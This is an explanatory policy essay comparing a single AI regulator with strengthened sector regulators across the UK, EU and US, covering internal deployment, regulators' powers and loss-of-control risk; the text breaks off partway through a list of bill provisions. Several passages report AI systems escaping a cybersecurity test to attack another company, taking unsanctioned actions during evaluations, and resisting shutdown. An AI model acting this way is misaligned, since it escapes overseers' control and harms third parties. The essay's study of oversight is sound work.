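# A new AI regulator or stronger sector regulators

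## What regulators do, and the designs on offer for AI

Governments that want to oversee artificial intelligence (AI) must decide which public body should do it. Some people would leave the work to the regulators that already supervise medicine, banking, data protection and other fields. Others want one new regulator for all AI, or one only for the few companies that build the most capable models. The United Kingdom chose its existing regulators in a 2023 white paper. The European Union set up an AI Office inside the European Commission to supervise general-purpose models, and members of the US Congress have proposed several new bodies. The disagreement is sharpest over risks that belong to no particular field. The main one is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it.

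### Where a regulator gets its powers

A regulator sets standards, checks whether organisations meet them, and takes action against those that do not. The Institute for Government's *What is regulation?*, an explainer from a British think tank, lists the usual sanctions as public naming, fines and other legal penalties, and a ban from the trade. Ministers do some of this work themselves. The transport secretary, for instance, can approve the technical requirements for road vehicles. Parliament can also give the powers to a body that works at arm's length from ministers. Such a body can build up technical expertise and keep its decisions consistent when governments change. The institute counted 116 regulators in the UK in March 2024, but the government publishes no full list.

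Regulators take different legal forms. According to the accountancy body ICAEW, the Competition and Markets Authority is a government department, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and other financial firms, is a private company limited by guarantee. Statute gives each regulator its powers and sets its remit, the matters on which it can act. A remit may cover a field, as the Care Quality Commission's covers health and social care in England, or one kind of harm wherever it occurs, as the data protection regulator's covers the misuse of personal records. The term "sector regulator" includes both kinds of body.

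A regulator has wide discretion over what to prioritise and how to use its enforcement powers, but only within its remit. *Part 8 Regulation*, a guide to the work of British civil servants, describes regulators as otherwise wholly bound by the text of their legislation. It says that where the text falls short, a regulator can only ask its parent department to change it. A court can overturn a decision that a regulator had no jurisdiction to make. This can leave gaps that expertise and goodwill cannot close, either because no regulator's remit covers a risk or because a regulator has the remit but lacks the powers to do anything useful, such as a right to examine the model that caused the harm.

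### One model in a bank, a hospital and a laboratory

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and companies can build it into many products. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A developer is the company that builds a model, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it.

Suppose a developer trains such a model and an English bank uses it to screen loan applications. The bank is the deployer, and an applicant it refuses is the affected person. The FCA already regulates how the bank treats its customers, and the data protection regulator oversees how it handles the applicant's records. Either can act without establishing how the developer trained the model, because the bank is responsible for its own lending.

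The chain is longer in the hospital. A software firm builds a diagnostic tool on the model and sells it to the hospital, whose doctors use it on patients. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) describes similar chains in EU law, where the provider of a general-purpose model deals with the provider of a high-risk system, who deals with a deployer. It also matches eighteen kinds of regulated product to Irish authorities, with one still undecided. Medical devices go to the Health Products Regulatory Authority, lifts to the Health and Safety Authority, and toys to the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission. The list covers the diagnostic tool if it is a medical device, but it does not cover the model underneath, because the model is not a product of any one kind.

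The developer's own research team also uses the model to write code, run experiments and help train a successor. In this case the developer and deployer are the same company, and a sector regulator has no customer, patient or product to start from. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only inside the organisation that developed it. The in-house version often has fewer safeguards than the customer version. Staff may use a variant that complies with any request, and may let it change experimental code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do.

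Such use is ordinary. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (revised in May 2026), notes that OpenAI had its model GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, and that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have used several 2026 models before the public did. Developers increasingly use highly capable models this way to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

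The bank, the hospital and the research team use the same model but have different regulators, or none. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that training establishes what a model can do, and every system built on it inherits those capabilities. A flaw in the model could therefore appear at the bank and the hospital at once, and their regulators could each order a local repair that left the model unfixed. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China and found that duties fall mostly on those who use AI. Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction placed a binding duty of evaluation on model developers.

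### Why loss of control has no natural sector

Definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the outcome must be. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, uses the term only for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it more broadly, as risks from people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The difference could matter legally. A regulator whose statute used the Code's wording might be able to act on a model that resisted shutdown in a test, while under the stricter wording it would have to argue that the test pointed to something much worse.

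*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in loss of control both AI systems that actively undermine control measures and people who passively cede control to them. People would cede control within sectors, as banks, hospitals and ministries each handed over some of their decisions. Each sector regulator would see the change in its own sector, but perhaps not the total.

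Active loss of control is harder to assign to a regulator. According to Bengio and colleagues, it requires a system with the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. A bank's regulator has some influence over the environment because it can press the bank to limit which systems the model may reach and which transactions it may make. Capabilities and propensities come mainly from training, which the bank does not conduct. In internal deployment, the developer alone decides how to train the model, what it may access and how closely anyone watches it, so the danger can begin before any regulated product exists. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025), an early primer on internal deployment, treated loss of control as one of two core threats when such deployment lacks governance.

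Kwon and Casper attribute the legal difficulty to product regulation, under which duties begin when something enters the market. Legislators can impose duties earlier. American nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies must send trial protocols and results to the US medicines regulator before and during testing. Existing sectors therefore offer precedents for early oversight, but none has a regulator that specializes in the training of AI models.

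In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had broken out of a cybersecurity test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Observers called this the first real-world case of loss of control (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The case fits the EU definition better than the stricter definition, but it began in a developer's own testing, so there was no deployer for a sector regulator to question. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models by agreement with developers, also recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents across ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues.

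Some researchers doubt that the severe loss-of-control scenarios deserve much official attention. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) rates their plausibility as weak. It still favours continued monitoring of the abilities that would make them possible, which requires access to the models. Official bodies differ in their priorities. South Korea's AI safety institute has loss of control within its mandate, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the model-testing body in the US Commerce Department, concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

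### Six powers

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report of November 2026, identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. Six of them correspond to powers that a regulator could hold itself, and these give a way of comparing the designs:

1. To set a threshold of acceptable risk. Without one, each developer decides how much danger is tolerable and a regulator has no line to enforce.
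2. To get access to models, including models that the developer has not released. AISI depends on voluntary cooperation, which guarantees no such access.
3. To have safety claims verified by someone other than the developer. A regulator's own staff could do the checking, or an independent verification organisation, meaning a private body that the government approves for the purpose.
4. To govern internal deployment, together with training and the containment of models under test.
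5. To receive incident reports. Hugging Face went to the police about the July attack before it knew whose models were responsible; a legal duty on developers would put their side of such events before a regulator as well.
6. To stop training or release. The committee writes of restricting or halting deployment, but for a danger that can begin in training, the power has to reach training too.

The other gaps the committee identified are safety evidence before release, safeguards for irreversible releases, liability, and protection for whistleblowers. Safety evidence and irreversible releases largely involve verifying and stopping. Liability and whistleblowing depend heavily on the courts and employment law, whichever regulator a country has.

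A regulator's other powers are worth less without power over internal deployment, because a right of access or a duty to report that starts at release would miss everything the research team did beforehand. Toh (2026) likewise argues that safeguards should cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases, in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, an analysis from the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU AI Act already covers internal uses.

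The power to stop also matters because, without it, a company can ignore an evaluator's findings. The Commons committee calls AISI an internationally recognised centre of expertise but adds that it is not a regulator, so a company whose own assessment of a model differs from AISI's is not obliged to act. Almost every evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues examined also lacked the power to act on its findings.

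### The designs

An AI-wide regulator is a single public body responsible for AI in every field. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, lists fragmented regulation among the problems with present protections. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the committee's remedy is a new oversight body "with teeth" for the entire AI supply chain. A frontier regulator covers only the most capable models and the companies that build them, and leaves banks and hospitals to their existing regulators. A coordinating body advises and aligns other regulators but cannot itself give orders to companies.

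| Design | Who acts | On whom | With which powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulators as they are | Existing regulators, each within its remit | Mostly deployers and makers of regulated products | Those in their present statutes |
| Sector regulators, empowered | The same bodies, with more money and staff | The same organisations, and developers where new law allows | Present powers, plus any of the six that new law adds |
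| AI-wide regulator | One public body for all AI | Developers, builders of AI products, and deployers in every field | Up to all six, plus powers over everyday uses |
| Frontier regulator | One public body beside the sector regulators | Developers of frontier models | Up to all six, for those models only |
| Coordinating body | A forum or central unit | Other regulators | Advice and shared guidance; none of the six |

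People who say they favour existing regulators may mean either relying on them to apply their present law to AI or empowering them with new law, money and staff. Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, took a position between the two in 2024. Computer Weekly reported his view that it was right to work through existing regulators, but that the next government should be ready to legislate quickly if any of them lacked the powers to be effective. Clark also worried about how little money regulators had compared with the major developers, and Tech Monitor reported that the committee suggested a levy on industry to fund regulators' AI work. A levy would help with staff and equipment but would not extend any regulator's remit. Experiments unconnected with finance, for example, would still be outside the FCA's remit.

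A government that creates a new body must also decide where to put it. SCSP's *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, a draft memo that circulated in the United States in 2023, weighs three locations. A standalone agency could keep problems that span several departments from being missed, but it would take time and money to set up and might move decisions away from people who know each sector. An office inside an existing department could use that department's staff and legal authority, but the department's established mission might narrow the office's view. A unit in the White House could coordinate but not regulate directly. Lewis and colleagues see a similar trade-off in Ireland, where a central authority would give firms a single place to go, while a distributed system would keep more sector expertise but make coordination harder.

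A frontier regulator also needs a legal definition of the models it covers, and legislators often base it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations carries systemic risk. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would therefore be presumed to fall under the EU's stricter rules but would not count as a frontier model in California.

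## The case for relying on and strengthening sector regulators

Supporters of relying on sector regulators argue that the risks of AI depend on how it is used. The same model can sort a shop's customer emails, where a mistake might lead to a refund, and help to read X-rays, where a mistake could kill a patient. Deciding how much error to tolerate therefore requires knowledge of the sector. Sector regulators already have that knowledge, along with inspectors, legal powers and a record of past cases. Supporters conclude that a government that wants better oversight of AI should give these regulators whatever they lack before it creates a new body.

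### The reasoning of the UK white paper

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper from Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, made this British policy. Ministers chose to regulate AI according to the outcomes it was likely to produce in a particular application, rather than set rules or risk levels for entire sectors or technologies. One of their examples was critical infrastructure, where an AI system might only look for superficial scratches on machinery. A law that classed every use in the sector as high-risk would burden such a system needlessly.

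A regulator that considers the context in which AI is used can also weigh its benefits. Regulators told the government that assessments of AI's risks should include what is lost by not using it. A medicines regulator that knows how often the existing method misses a tumour can tell whether an imperfect diagnostic tool would be an improvement.

Under this approach, ministers also did not need a rigid legal definition of AI, because they planned no blanket rules for particular technologies. They described AI as adaptive, meaning that systems infer patterns from data and may develop abilities their programmers did not foresee, and autonomous, meaning that some systems make decisions without a person's continuing control. Each regulator could work out what these characteristics meant in its own field.

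Five principles would apply across all sectors:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** Systems should work reliably throughout their lives, and organisations should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI and how the system reaches its decisions, in as much detail as the risk warrants.
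- **Fairness.** Systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance.** It should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its supply and use.
- **Contestability and redress.** Where appropriate, people should be able to challenge a decision that harms them.

Existing regulators would interpret these principles within their remits, sometimes jointly. The white paper describes a hypothetical recruitment firm that uses AI to shortlist job applicants. The equality regulator, the data protection regulator and the inspectorate for employment agencies could together tell the firm how to check for bias, what to disclose and how a rejected applicant might complain.

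UK ministers argued that a new cross-sector regulator would create complexity and confusion, and would probably conflict with existing regulators. Their evidence was indirect, because the businesses they consulted had complained about conflicting demands from existing regulators, a problem that arose without an AI regulator. The argument still has some force. An insurer that uses AI to set premiums may already have to comply with data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law. A new body would add a fifth set of rules unless it took over part of the other four, in which case one regulator would supervise the pricing algorithm and another would supervise the rest of the insurer.

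The principles had no statutory force at first because the government feared that onerous new legislation would hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to changes in the technology. It expected to legislate later for a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, but said it would drop the idea if monitoring showed that the framework worked without it. Some regulators had already warned that they lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles. The duty would have partly addressed this. It would have required regulators to take account of each principle, but they could still have decided that their sector needed no action, and they would have gained no new powers over companies.

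The last element was a set of central support functions. Government would monitor whether the framework was working, keep a register of AI risks across the economy, scan for new risks, help regulators interpret the principles consistently, and advise businesses. A 2022 policy paper had proposed only a small coordinating layer, and many of the 130 or more organisations and individuals who responded wanted something stronger. Ministers said explicitly that these functions did not amount to a new AI regulator, though they were open to moving the work to an independent body eventually.

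### Risks that fall between remits

The UK government accepted that some risks would fall outside every regulator's remit, and gave examples. Legal services regulators oversee only six kinds of work, so none of them would oversee an AI system that wrote wills or contracts, though many people would consider that legal work. Self-driving cars raised a larger problem, because road safety law relies on licensing human drivers and regulators could not apply it to software that does the driving.

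Ministers did not want regulators to fill gaps by interpreting their remits too broadly. Doing so could invite a court challenge and add to the confusion. The white paper gave a central risk function, a unit in government, the job of identifying risks that no regulator clearly covered and suggesting remedies, such as a change to a regulator's remit. Government and Parliament would then have to act on those suggestions.

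The risks this unit was to monitor included "high impact but low probability" ones, such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). This is the closest the white paper comes to discussing loss of control. The unit could have monitored such a risk and advised ministers about it, but it would have had none of the six powers over a developer.

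The 2023 white paper described large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, as unlikely to be "directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator". Ministers nevertheless considered specific regulatory action premature, because it might stifle innovation and slow adoption, and chose to wait for more evidence. They raised the possibility of monitoring the compute that developers used in training, possibly with a legal duty to report models over a certain size.

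Another worry was a shortage of AI skills, which the government's research had found at many regulators, though not all. The main cause was recruitment, since regulators were competing for a limited supply of candidates. One option was a shared pool of experts that any regulator could draw on.

### The 2020 finding and its condition

*Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards* (2020), a report by the Committee on Standards in Public Life, rejected a new regulator three years before the white paper did. The committee, which advises the prime minister on standards of conduct in public life, had studied the use of AI in public services. It reasoned that a new regulator "would inevitably overlap with existing regulatory bodies" (quoted in Legal Futures, *Standards committee backs AI "regulatory assurance body"*).

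The committee attached the condition that a central body guide regulators, because it thought they were unlikely to cope with AI otherwise. It recommended a "regulatory assurance body" to find gaps in regulation and advise both regulators and government. It proposed the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an existing advisory unit, for this role, and wanted ministers to clarify the centre's purpose and then make it independent by statute.

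In the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report* (2021), ministers made no commitment to put the centre on a statutory footing. They pointed to a new forum of three digital regulators and a working group of 32 regulators and other organisations as ways to find regulatory gaps. In August 2023 the committee wrote in its *submission to Lords Communications and Digital Committee Inquiry on Large Language Models* (2023) that the centre's functions were still unclear and that its description of itself did not mention finding regulatory gaps. The committee also believed that most regulators lacked the expertise and resources to deal with generative AI.

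Anyone who cites the 2020 finding in support of sector regulators should therefore cite its condition too. The inquiry also predated the wide use of large language models, and the committee warned that its evidence might no longer be comprehensive. Relying on existing regulators works best where regulation was good before AI arrived. In the committee's evidence, healthcare practitioners were confident about AI because medicine already had standards for testing new technologies and reporting on them. Policing had no equivalent, and the evidence suggested that policing was more typical of the public sector.

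### The American arguments

In the United States, the debate intensified after a Senate hearing in May 2023, at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and several senators discussed a new agency to license powerful AI systems. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, also testified and disagreed with the idea. In *Why a single AI regulator just won't work* (2023), in The Hill, she argued that AI's risk to society arises where it affects people, so regulators should concentrate on particular uses. A new AI agency, in her view, would lack the Federal Railroad Administration's understanding of railways, for example. She wrote that Congress should make "every agency an AI agency", with money to hire experts and help from a central AI body that would advise but not regulate.

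Montgomery denied any corporate self-interest, though IBM sells AI systems and would have been subject to a new agency. Her premise matters more than that possible conflict of interest. It fits the bank and the hospital well but not internal deployment, where a model may have no contact with the public until something has gone wrong, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

In *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, a June 2023 post for the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal association, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argued that legislators create agencies to have specialists. They conceded some advantage in collecting the technical knowledge common to AI in one place. But they argued that deciding whether and how to regulate a use of AI takes different knowledge, which varies from transport to policing to music and which dozens of agencies already have.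 An agency that knew enough to regulate every use would be regulating the whole economy. Thierer and Chilson called such an agency a "shadow legislator" because it would take over decisions that belong to Congress and the existing agencies.

Thierer and Chilson also pointed out that the United States has never had a dedicated regulator for software, computers or consumer electronics. It has relied instead on the courts, consumer protection law, competition and rules for particular applications such as medical devices. Several agencies can also order unsafe products off the market, whether or not they contain AI. Where gaps remained, Thierer and Chilson wanted policymakers to first consider supplementing an agency that already knew the industry. They also thought a dedicated AI agency would be especially prone to regulatory capture.

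People with different politics supported this position. At ITIF's June 2023 panel, *Does the US Need a New AI Regulator?*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman said he favoured regulating outcomes, such as discrimination in hiring or lending, rather than models or algorithms. According to TechTarget's *U.S. doesn't need a new AI regulator, experts argue*, Lee Tiedrich of Duke University told the same audience that existing law had gaps and did not explain, for instance, what it means for AI to be fair. Tiedrich wanted each agency to review its own capacity before Congress decided on anything new. SCSP's *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases* repeats the group's 2022 advice to govern AI by sector and give regulators the resources to do so.

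The Trump White House took up the argument in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked Congress not to create a new federal rule-making body for AI and to rely on existing regulators "with subject matter expertise" and on industry-led standards. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, endorsed that passage in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*. The framework only makes recommendations, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that it creates no legal duties and directs no agency to do anything.

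The administration has not been entirely consistent. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said it was considering allowing the release of advanced models only once they had been "proven safe", like a drug. The critics of the 2023 licensing proposals replied in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026) that a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to reach approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while an AI model is often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. They added that a drug has a specific use to test, unlike a general-purpose model. Their main historical example is the beta blocker propranolol, which the FDA approved three years after it became available in Europe. This is evidence against requiring advance approval by any body, but because the FDA is itself an expert sector regulator, it does little to show that existing agencies would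 do better than a new one.

### Engler's plan for empowering agencies

A government can accept all this and still conclude that its sector regulators are too weak. Alex Engler, then a fellow at Brookings, a Washington think tank, drew that conclusion in *Proposing the CASC* (Engler, 2023) and gave the details in Brookings' *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation*. He was writing about software that helps decide who gets a job, a mortgage, a tenancy, a university place or medical care. Federal agencies oversee many of these decisions, but they often lack the power to demand the data and code behind them, the skills to audit the software, or the authority to make rules for it.

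He proposed two new powers for about fifteen agencies, including those for consumer finance, labour, education, housing and equal employment. The first is the administrative subpoena, a legal order that an agency can issue itself. It would let an agency obtain data, documents, code and the models themselves, and interview the people who built or used them. The agency could serve the order on developers as well as deployers if the software significantly affected something it already regulated. It could then audit a single system or review a whole market. Brookings' *The AI regulatory toolbox* lists inaccuracy, discrimination and misuse of data among the flaws that such audits have exposed.

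The second power is to make binding rules for a category of software, such as programs that rank job applications. An agency would use it by giving the category a new legal label, the Critical Algorithmic Systems Classification (CASC). To do so it would have to show three things:

1. **Risk of harm.** The software can endanger access to health care, economic opportunity or essential services.
2. **Extent of impact.** All the systems in the category together affect a large number of US residents, for which Engler suggests perhaps 500,000, or more than 25% of a particular group, such as the members of one occupation.
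3. **Existing authority.** The software makes or affects decisions that the agency already regulates.

Suppose the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) suspects that programs for ranking job applications disadvantage older applicants. It documents the category and uses subpoenas to examine the leading products and their effects. If the evidence meets the three criteria, it proposes rules, takes public comments and issues the classification. The rules might require vendors to test for discrimination, keep their data and models for a set period, or tell applicants that software is assessing them. Employers might have to offer a human alternative on reasonable request. The commission would keep using subpoenas to monitor the market, and could seek court orders, compensation and civil penalties against firms that broke the rules.

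This would close a gap in the law. Engler notes that the EEOC cannot directly enforce discrimination law against a vendor that builds and sells a biased hiring system. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act similarly does not cover vendors of algorithmic credit scores, even though they influence who can borrow. Regulating a few vendors is also easier than pursuing every employer or lender that buys from them.

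Engler objects to a central algorithm agency because it would split oversight of a single decision between two regulators. Suppose that software scores a mortgage application and a loan officer decides whether to follow the score. The central agency would judge the score, and the housing or banking regulator would judge the officer. As software took over more of the work, oversight would shift to the central agency, even though the applicants and the law were the same. Engler does think a new agency is worth considering for data privacy and online platforms.

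Engler acknowledges that agencies would still need money and staff, and that they would tend to act after a type of software had spread, since the impact test requires it to affect many people first. American rule-making is also slow, and he cites a study of sixteen cases by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, in which the average rule took four years. Three or four generations of models could come and go in that time at the pace the FDA's critics describe. The harm from this delay is limited because a CASC rule applies to a category of software whatever technique it uses, so a rule about ranking job applicants would still apply after a change of model.

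The same criteria exclude frontier research from the proposal. Internal deployment of a frontier model would fail all three tests because it does not decide anyone's access to credit or health care, does not affect a large population of residents, and does not involve a decision that a listed agency regulates. Engler did not set out to cover it and says that the CASC is not meant to widen the scope of federal regulation. The useful part of the proposal for frontier models is the subpoena, which shows how a legislature could give a regulator access to a developer's models without the developer's consent.

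### Amending old statutes one at a time

The obvious objection to relying on sector regulators is that legislatures wrote the existing statutes for other problems. Drafters who had in mind human drivers, high-street solicitors or lenders with paper files did not provide for software that drives, writes wills or supplies credit scores to thousands of banks.

Defenders reply that legislators can fix each of these faults separately. They can bring vendors of credit scores under the credit law, let the EEOC act against the makers of hiring software, and write rules for driverless vehicles. They can draft each amendment in terms that the sector already understands, and a mistake in one does not affect the others. The UK government similarly argued that Parliament could reliably pass targeted measures, including amendments to existing laws, as problems appeared. Engler calls a comprehensive updating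 of American civil rights and consumer law "unquestionably better" than his own plan, which he offers because Congress may never manage it. FedScoop's *A new idea for AI regulation* also presents the plan as an imperfect solution.

The reply is therefore stronger in Britain, where a government with a majority can usually change the law, than in the United States. In either country somebody has to notice the fault, which is why Montgomery, the 2020 committee and the white paper all called for a central body of experts alongside the regulators. There must also be a suitable statute to amend, as there is for credit scoring and road safety. To cover the training of general-purpose models, Parliament would first have to decide which regulator's remit to extend, and in 2023 the government thought it too early to choose.

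## The case for one regulator for all AI

Parliament could avoid choosing which remit to extend by making one body responsible for AI in every field. On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers from several parties, called for an AI Bill and a new regulator of this kind. The committee had held ten sessions of oral evidence and received more than 70 written submissions, and it described the law that applies to AI in the UK as "patchy and confused". Its inquiry was mainly about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy, but its proposals also cover AI systems that could escape human control.

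### The Joint Committee's findings and its regulator

The committee found that many regulators deal with some of the harms of AI but no single body coordinates them, so people can be harmed and have no way to get redress. It also criticised developers' freedom to pass legal liability on to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are badly placed to find a fault. For example, a bank that unfairly rejects applicants because of a flaw in a model it bought may be held liable for that flaw, even though the developer is much better able to find and correct it.

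The committee also complains that regulators act too late. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), an announcement that accompanied the report, UK law applies to AI mainly when it is deployed, and regulators cannot test systems before release or prevent their release. This is a fair description of hiring software and general-purpose models, but not of the riskier medical devices, which already need an assessment before sale.

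The committee wants a single, independent statutory oversight body. It would monitor the harms and risks of AI, serve as the central point of contact for people with concerns, write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and punish wrongdoing. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that the body could also take systems off the market. The Bill itself would contain broad principles, because a regulator can update a code faster than Parliament can amend a statute.

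A company's duties would depend on the risk. Software that helps to plan a party would face few requirements. A system that posed a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone provided or deployed it. Before selling a program that ranks job applicants, for example, a company might have to show that the program did not discriminate. The committee would ban some uses, including subliminal techniques and software that infers people's emotions. The exact list would follow a public consultation.

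The ban would cover developing and providing very powerful AI systems, such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), if they risked causing widespread and very serious harm. The committee counted "the capacity to evade effective human control" as such harm. Because the ban would cover development, a company could break it with a model it never released. The approval requirement is narrower, and a developer might argue that its own staff's use of a model was neither provision nor deployment.

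Enforcing the ban would be difficult because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. A regulator would need access to unreleased models, a test for the capacity to evade control, and the power to stop work before it was sure a model had that capacity. The OpenAI models that broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026 evaded one set of controls, but the definition in the Bill or a code would determine whether they had evaded "effective human control".

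The committee's announcement does not propose to abolish any existing regulator or transfer its powers. A Bill would therefore have to specify whose decision prevailed if, for example, the new body approved a hiring program that the equality regulator considered discriminatory. The committee is also concerned that AISI lacks statutory power, but the report treats AISI separately from the new regulator. AISI could keep testing models, and the regulator could act on the results. If the regulator built its own laboratory instead, the two would compete for the same few specialists.

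Ministers had two months to reply. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which ten campaigners and researchers addressed to the prime minister, says the deadline was 14 November and the government had still not responded. The letter is dated 17 November, and the group published it online on 1 December.

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, has also proposed a ban on superintelligence, which more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support. The government, however, said this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. That month ministers tabled a clause for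 the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The state could then gain access to models without Parliament creating an independent regulator.

### One place for expertise, rules and complaints

At least 13 UK regulators have remits relating to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, and each needs people who understand the technology. In *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* (Holmes, 2026), Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who has campaigned for an AI Bill since 2023, argues that several regulators that know their fields but have little experience of AI "look like no competent regulator at all".

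An AI-wide regulator could put scarce specialists in one team. The team could examine a general-purpose model once and share the results with everyone who supervised products built on it. If the model gave less accurate answers about women than about men, the regulator could order the developer to correct it, so that each sector regulator would not have to order a separate fix. A new body would still need money. Existing regulators told the Joint Committee in February 2026 that statutory powers alone would not be enough.

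Consistent rules would help companies and the public. Under the 2023 white paper, each regulator decides what "appropriate transparency" means in its own field, so someone rejected by software for a job may learn less than someone rejected for a loan. The Joint Committee would require organisations in every field to disclose when they use an AI system that significantly affects people, and to explain what they use it for. Such a general duty would also apply in fields that have no regulator.

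Uniform rules are harder to defend when they set how safe or accurate a system must be. The Joint Committee would vary those obligations with risk, but judging how risky a particular use is takes knowledge of the field.

The argument for a single place to complain is based on how little people know about the decisions that affect them. Holmes (2025), in *AI 8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate*, describes a composite case of a benefit claimant whose payments stop, possibly because of an algorithm, and who cannot find out why or where to appeal. He cites an investigation by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which found that an algorithm had wrongly flagged 200,000 housing benefit claimants for possible fraud or error.

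Such a claimant cannot choose the right regulator without knowing whether the cause was misuse of data, discrimination or an official's mistake. With a single point of contact, the regulator would have to work that out. This would be a real improvement only if the regulator could also obtain the records and secure a correction. A central office that only forwarded letters would save the claimant some searching, but the same bodies would still decide the outcome.

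### A single point of responsibility

In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, identified several fields with no clear overall regulator for AI, Computer Weekly reported. No regulator comprehensively monitors recruitment and employment, an uneven network of bodies covers education and policing, and some activities of central government departments have no direct regulator.

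When something goes wrong in one of these fields, each regulator can truthfully say that the matter is outside its remit. A single regulator responsible for all AI could not say this. A parliamentary committee would know whom to summon, and the head of the regulator would have to explain why it had not acted or which power it lacked.

The argument for a single AI regulator is strongest for the risk of losing control of an AI system. Its remit would not depend on there being a patient or a borrower, so it could cover a model that a developer used only for research. But without the power to enter a laboratory or stop a training run, it could do little to prevent a loss of control and would mainly take the blame for one.

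A law that created an AI-wide regulator would also have to define AI, which the white paper avoided doing. Holmes's bill defines it partly by automated processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities". His 2025 report describes a young woman waiting for a liver transplant. The national scheme ranks patients by a score that uses registry data to predict the benefit of a transplant, with age as one of the variables. She might well want to challenge her score, but it is debatable whether a statistical formula of this kind approximates cognitive abilities. If it does not, she would be outside the AI regulator's remit too. Parliament could choose a broader definition, but that would bring a great deal of ordinary software under the regulator.

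### What each proposed body could order

Proposals for an "AI regulator" differ greatly in the powers they would give it. Holmes introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the House of Lords in November 2023 as a private member's bill, meaning one not proposed by the government. It would require ministers to create an AI Authority. Under UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, the Authority would make sure that other regulators took account of AI consistently, look for gaps in their responsibilities, coordinate a review of existing law, monitor risks across the economy and accredit independent auditors. It would also have to consider the white paper's five principles, among others.

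The bill would impose duties on companies through regulations that ministers would make after consulting the Authority:

- A business that develops, deploys or uses AI would have to appoint an AI officer and let accredited auditors examine its processes and systems.
- Anyone involved in training AI would have to give the Authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property used, with an assurance of informed consent.
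- Suppliers of AI products would have to give customers clear warnings and labels.

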